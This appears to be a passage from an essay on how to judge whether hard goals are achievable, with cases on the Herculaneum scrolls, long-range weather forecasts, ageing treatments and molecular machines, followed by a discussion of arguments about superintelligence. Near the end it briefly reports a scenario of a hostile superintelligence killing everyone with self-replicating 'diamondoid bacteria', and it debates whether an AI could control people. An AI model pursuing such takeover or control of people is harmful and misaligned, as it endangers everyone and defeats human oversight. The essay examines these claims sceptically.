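| Evidence against | Scans with no trace of ink | No improvement on long-run averages | Death rates that keep rising with age | Repeated failure of simple building steps |

### The Herculaneum scrolls

In AD 79 Vesuvius buried a library at Herculaneum and charred its papyrus scrolls. Unrolling them usually breaks them. An X-ray scan can record the inside of a closed scroll in three dimensions, and software can trace the rolled sheet and flatten its image. By 2016 the computer scientist Brent Seales and his colleagues had used this method to read a burnt Hebrew scroll from En-Gedi. But the En-Gedi ink probably contained metal, which stands out in X-rays, whereas the Herculaneum ink is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus.

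A sceptic who argued that X-rays can't separate carbon from carbon would have been assuming that ink differs from papyrus only in its chemistry. In 2023 Casey Handmer, an entrant in a prize competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, noticed a faint cracked texture where ink had dried on the surface. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a program to find this texture and uncovered the Greek word for "purple". By the end of the year he and two others had recovered more than 2,000 letters, about 5 per cent of the scroll.

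This end suited machine learning unusually well. Broken fragments with visible letters supplied examples to learn from, and scholars could quickly see whether the output was Greek. The program examined patches too small to hold a whole letter, so it was unlikely to be inventing words. In May 2025 researchers read the title of another closed scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus. So by 2026 there was no doubt that people could read text inside a closed scroll. Researchers still have to scan and trace hundreds of them, and some may be too damaged for this.

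### Weather two months ahead

Most estimates put the limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks, far short of two months. The much higher estimate mentioned earlier and the work with Google's GraphCast are reasons to call success very unlikely rather than impossible.

A computer could test a claimed forecasting method in an afternoon. Suppose it rains in a city on 40 per cent of February days. Someone who always gives rain a 40 per cent chance will have an average squared error of 0.24. The new method would have to score clearly below 0.24 on many past Februaries that it had not learned from. Some weather websites already publish daily forecasts two months ahead, but nobody has shown that they reliably beat long-run averages.

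A related end is easier to reach. Forecasters can sometimes say that a season will probably be warmer or wetter than usual, because ocean temperatures change slowly. That may be enough for a farmer choosing a crop, but it won't help someone choosing a wedding date.

### A treatment that stops ageing

No known law requires human bodies to wear out. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder increases in an isolated system, but a living body takes in energy and uses it to repair itself. Hydras, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish, can live for years in a laboratory without becoming more likely to die. But they constantly replace most of their cells, and people could not replace their brain cells so freely without risking their memories. Hydras therefore show that some animals can avoid ageing, but they don't prove that humans can.

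Even a treatment that completely stopped ageing would need a trial of several years to show that it worked, and one that only slowed ageing would need a longer trial. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, and a treatment that stopped ageing would hold them level. Suppose 10,000 people aged 65 take the treatment, another 10,000 do not, and the death rate at 65 is 1.5 per cent a year. After two years, about 295 treated people and 320 untreated people would have died, a difference that chance could easily produce. After five years, the figures would be about 720 and 900, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

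Researchers would like a quicker check, such as epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. But nobody has shown that a drug that lowers the reading makes people live longer. Trials also need consent and money. In the 2010s, American researchers designed a six-year trial in about 3,000 older people to test whether the diabetes drug metformin delayed several diseases of old age. About a decade later, they still had not raised all the money.

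As of 2026, no treatment had slowed ageing as a whole in people. A strong reasoner could plausibly find one that does, because biologists have many untested ideas and working examples in animals. The claim that it could stop ageing completely within five years is much less plausible, because the final trial alone could take that long.

### Self-replicating molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. A billion-atom machine that placed a million atoms a second would copy itself in about 17 minutes.

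The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected in 2001 that such a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. To control a reaction, the machine would have to control many neighbouring atoms at once. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers, and the atoms they held might stick to them. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler answered that his designs didn't use such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Without something like an enzyme, he argued, pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce the desired reaction.

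Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley was right that a ribosome is a poor precedent for a machine that builds diamond in a vacuum. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing could become, and it recommended experiments.

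Experiments since then have made limited progress. In 2008 a team led by researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to arrange about a dozen silicon atoms into letters, which took around an hour and a half. At that rate, a machine of a billion atoms would take more than 10,000 years to build. This doesn't prove that fast assembly is impossible, since Drexler planned to use molecular tools instead of a large microscope, but somebody would have to make the first of those tools.

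Yudkowsky has suggested that a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-replicating machines with diamond-like structures. In a 2023 review of the research behind this idea, titotal found that most of it was simulation and that nobody had built even a small diamond structure by placing its atoms mechanically. titotal also doubted that an AI system could skip the laboratory work, because accurate quantum simulations of large structures need enormous computing power.

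Proteins may offer an indirect route. Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could first design proteins that act as simple machines, then use these to build better ones. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded work on designing proteins and on predicting their shapes with AI. It is therefore reasonable to expect new protein machines, and a microbe with many redesigned parts would be a self-replicating machine of a kind. Nobody had built Drexler's diamond version by 2026, and success with proteins would be only modest evidence that anyone could.

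### Errors on both sides

A common mistake is to treat "I see no route" as "there is no route". Rutherford made this mistake if he really said "ever", and so would someone who concluded that the scrolls could never be read because ink and papyrus both contain carbon. As the earlier calculation of failed searches showed, not seeing a route is weak evidence that none exists unless somebody has searched well.

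The opposite mistake is to answer every objection by appealing to an undefined superintelligence. If a critic says that molecular machines need years of experiments, a supporter can answer that a superintelligence would find a way to avoid the experiments. The supporter could give the same answer to any objection to any end, including the two-month weather forecast, so it doesn't help distinguish possible ends from impossible ones. It also prevents a system's failure from counting as evidence against the claim, because the supporter can say that the system wasn't intelligent enough.

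The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a related criticism in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and they could calculate an answer because they understood the relevant nuclear reactions fairly well. Cegłowski accepts that minds much more intelligent than ours may be possible, but he objects that arguments about superintelligence rely on a vague idea of intelligence, so no comparable calculation can be made.

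He also doubts that intelligence brings control over others. His example is Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could understand the cat far better than it understood him and still fail. But he could have asked somebody else to lift the cat into the carrier, which people do with unwilling cats every day. The example works only if Hawking has no helpers, equipment or time, so anyone who uses it to argue that an AI system could not control others has to say which of these the system would lack.

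The common saying that "intelligence is not magic" is true in that no reasoner can break the laws of physics, but it doesn't help us determine which ends those laws allow. In 2022, for example, it would not have helped anyone work out whether the ink in the scrolls could be read.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a forum post, replies that people already do things that look impossible. Trevor Rainbolt can name the country in a photograph after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Stephen Wiltshire drew a detailed panorama of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight. Magnus Carlsen has played chess against ten opponents at once while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded armed bank robbers to surrender by phone. Joaquín “El Chapo” Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.

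Commenters found weaknesses in most of these examples. Rainbolt's best-known video shows only his best guesses, and he credits his skill largely to practice. A camera can do what Wiltshire did. The bank robbers may have had good reasons to surrender anyway. Guzmán had money for bribes, and his brother ran much of the business. One commenter replied that the important change would come if a single system had all these abilities and could run many copies of itself. That combination would matter a great deal, but nobody can infer it from five people who each have one remarkable ability.

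The reply shows that a feeling of impossibility is a poor guide, because people feel it even about things that others have already done. It is not evidence that intelligence could reach any particular end that nobody has reached.

A useful claim includes the reasoner's resources and a deadline. "A superintelligence could cure ageing" includes neither. A more useful claim would be that an AI system with today's scientific literature, twenty laboratories and ten years could double the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice. Critics could then ask which experiments the system would run and how long each would take, and after ten years anyone could check how long the mice had lived.
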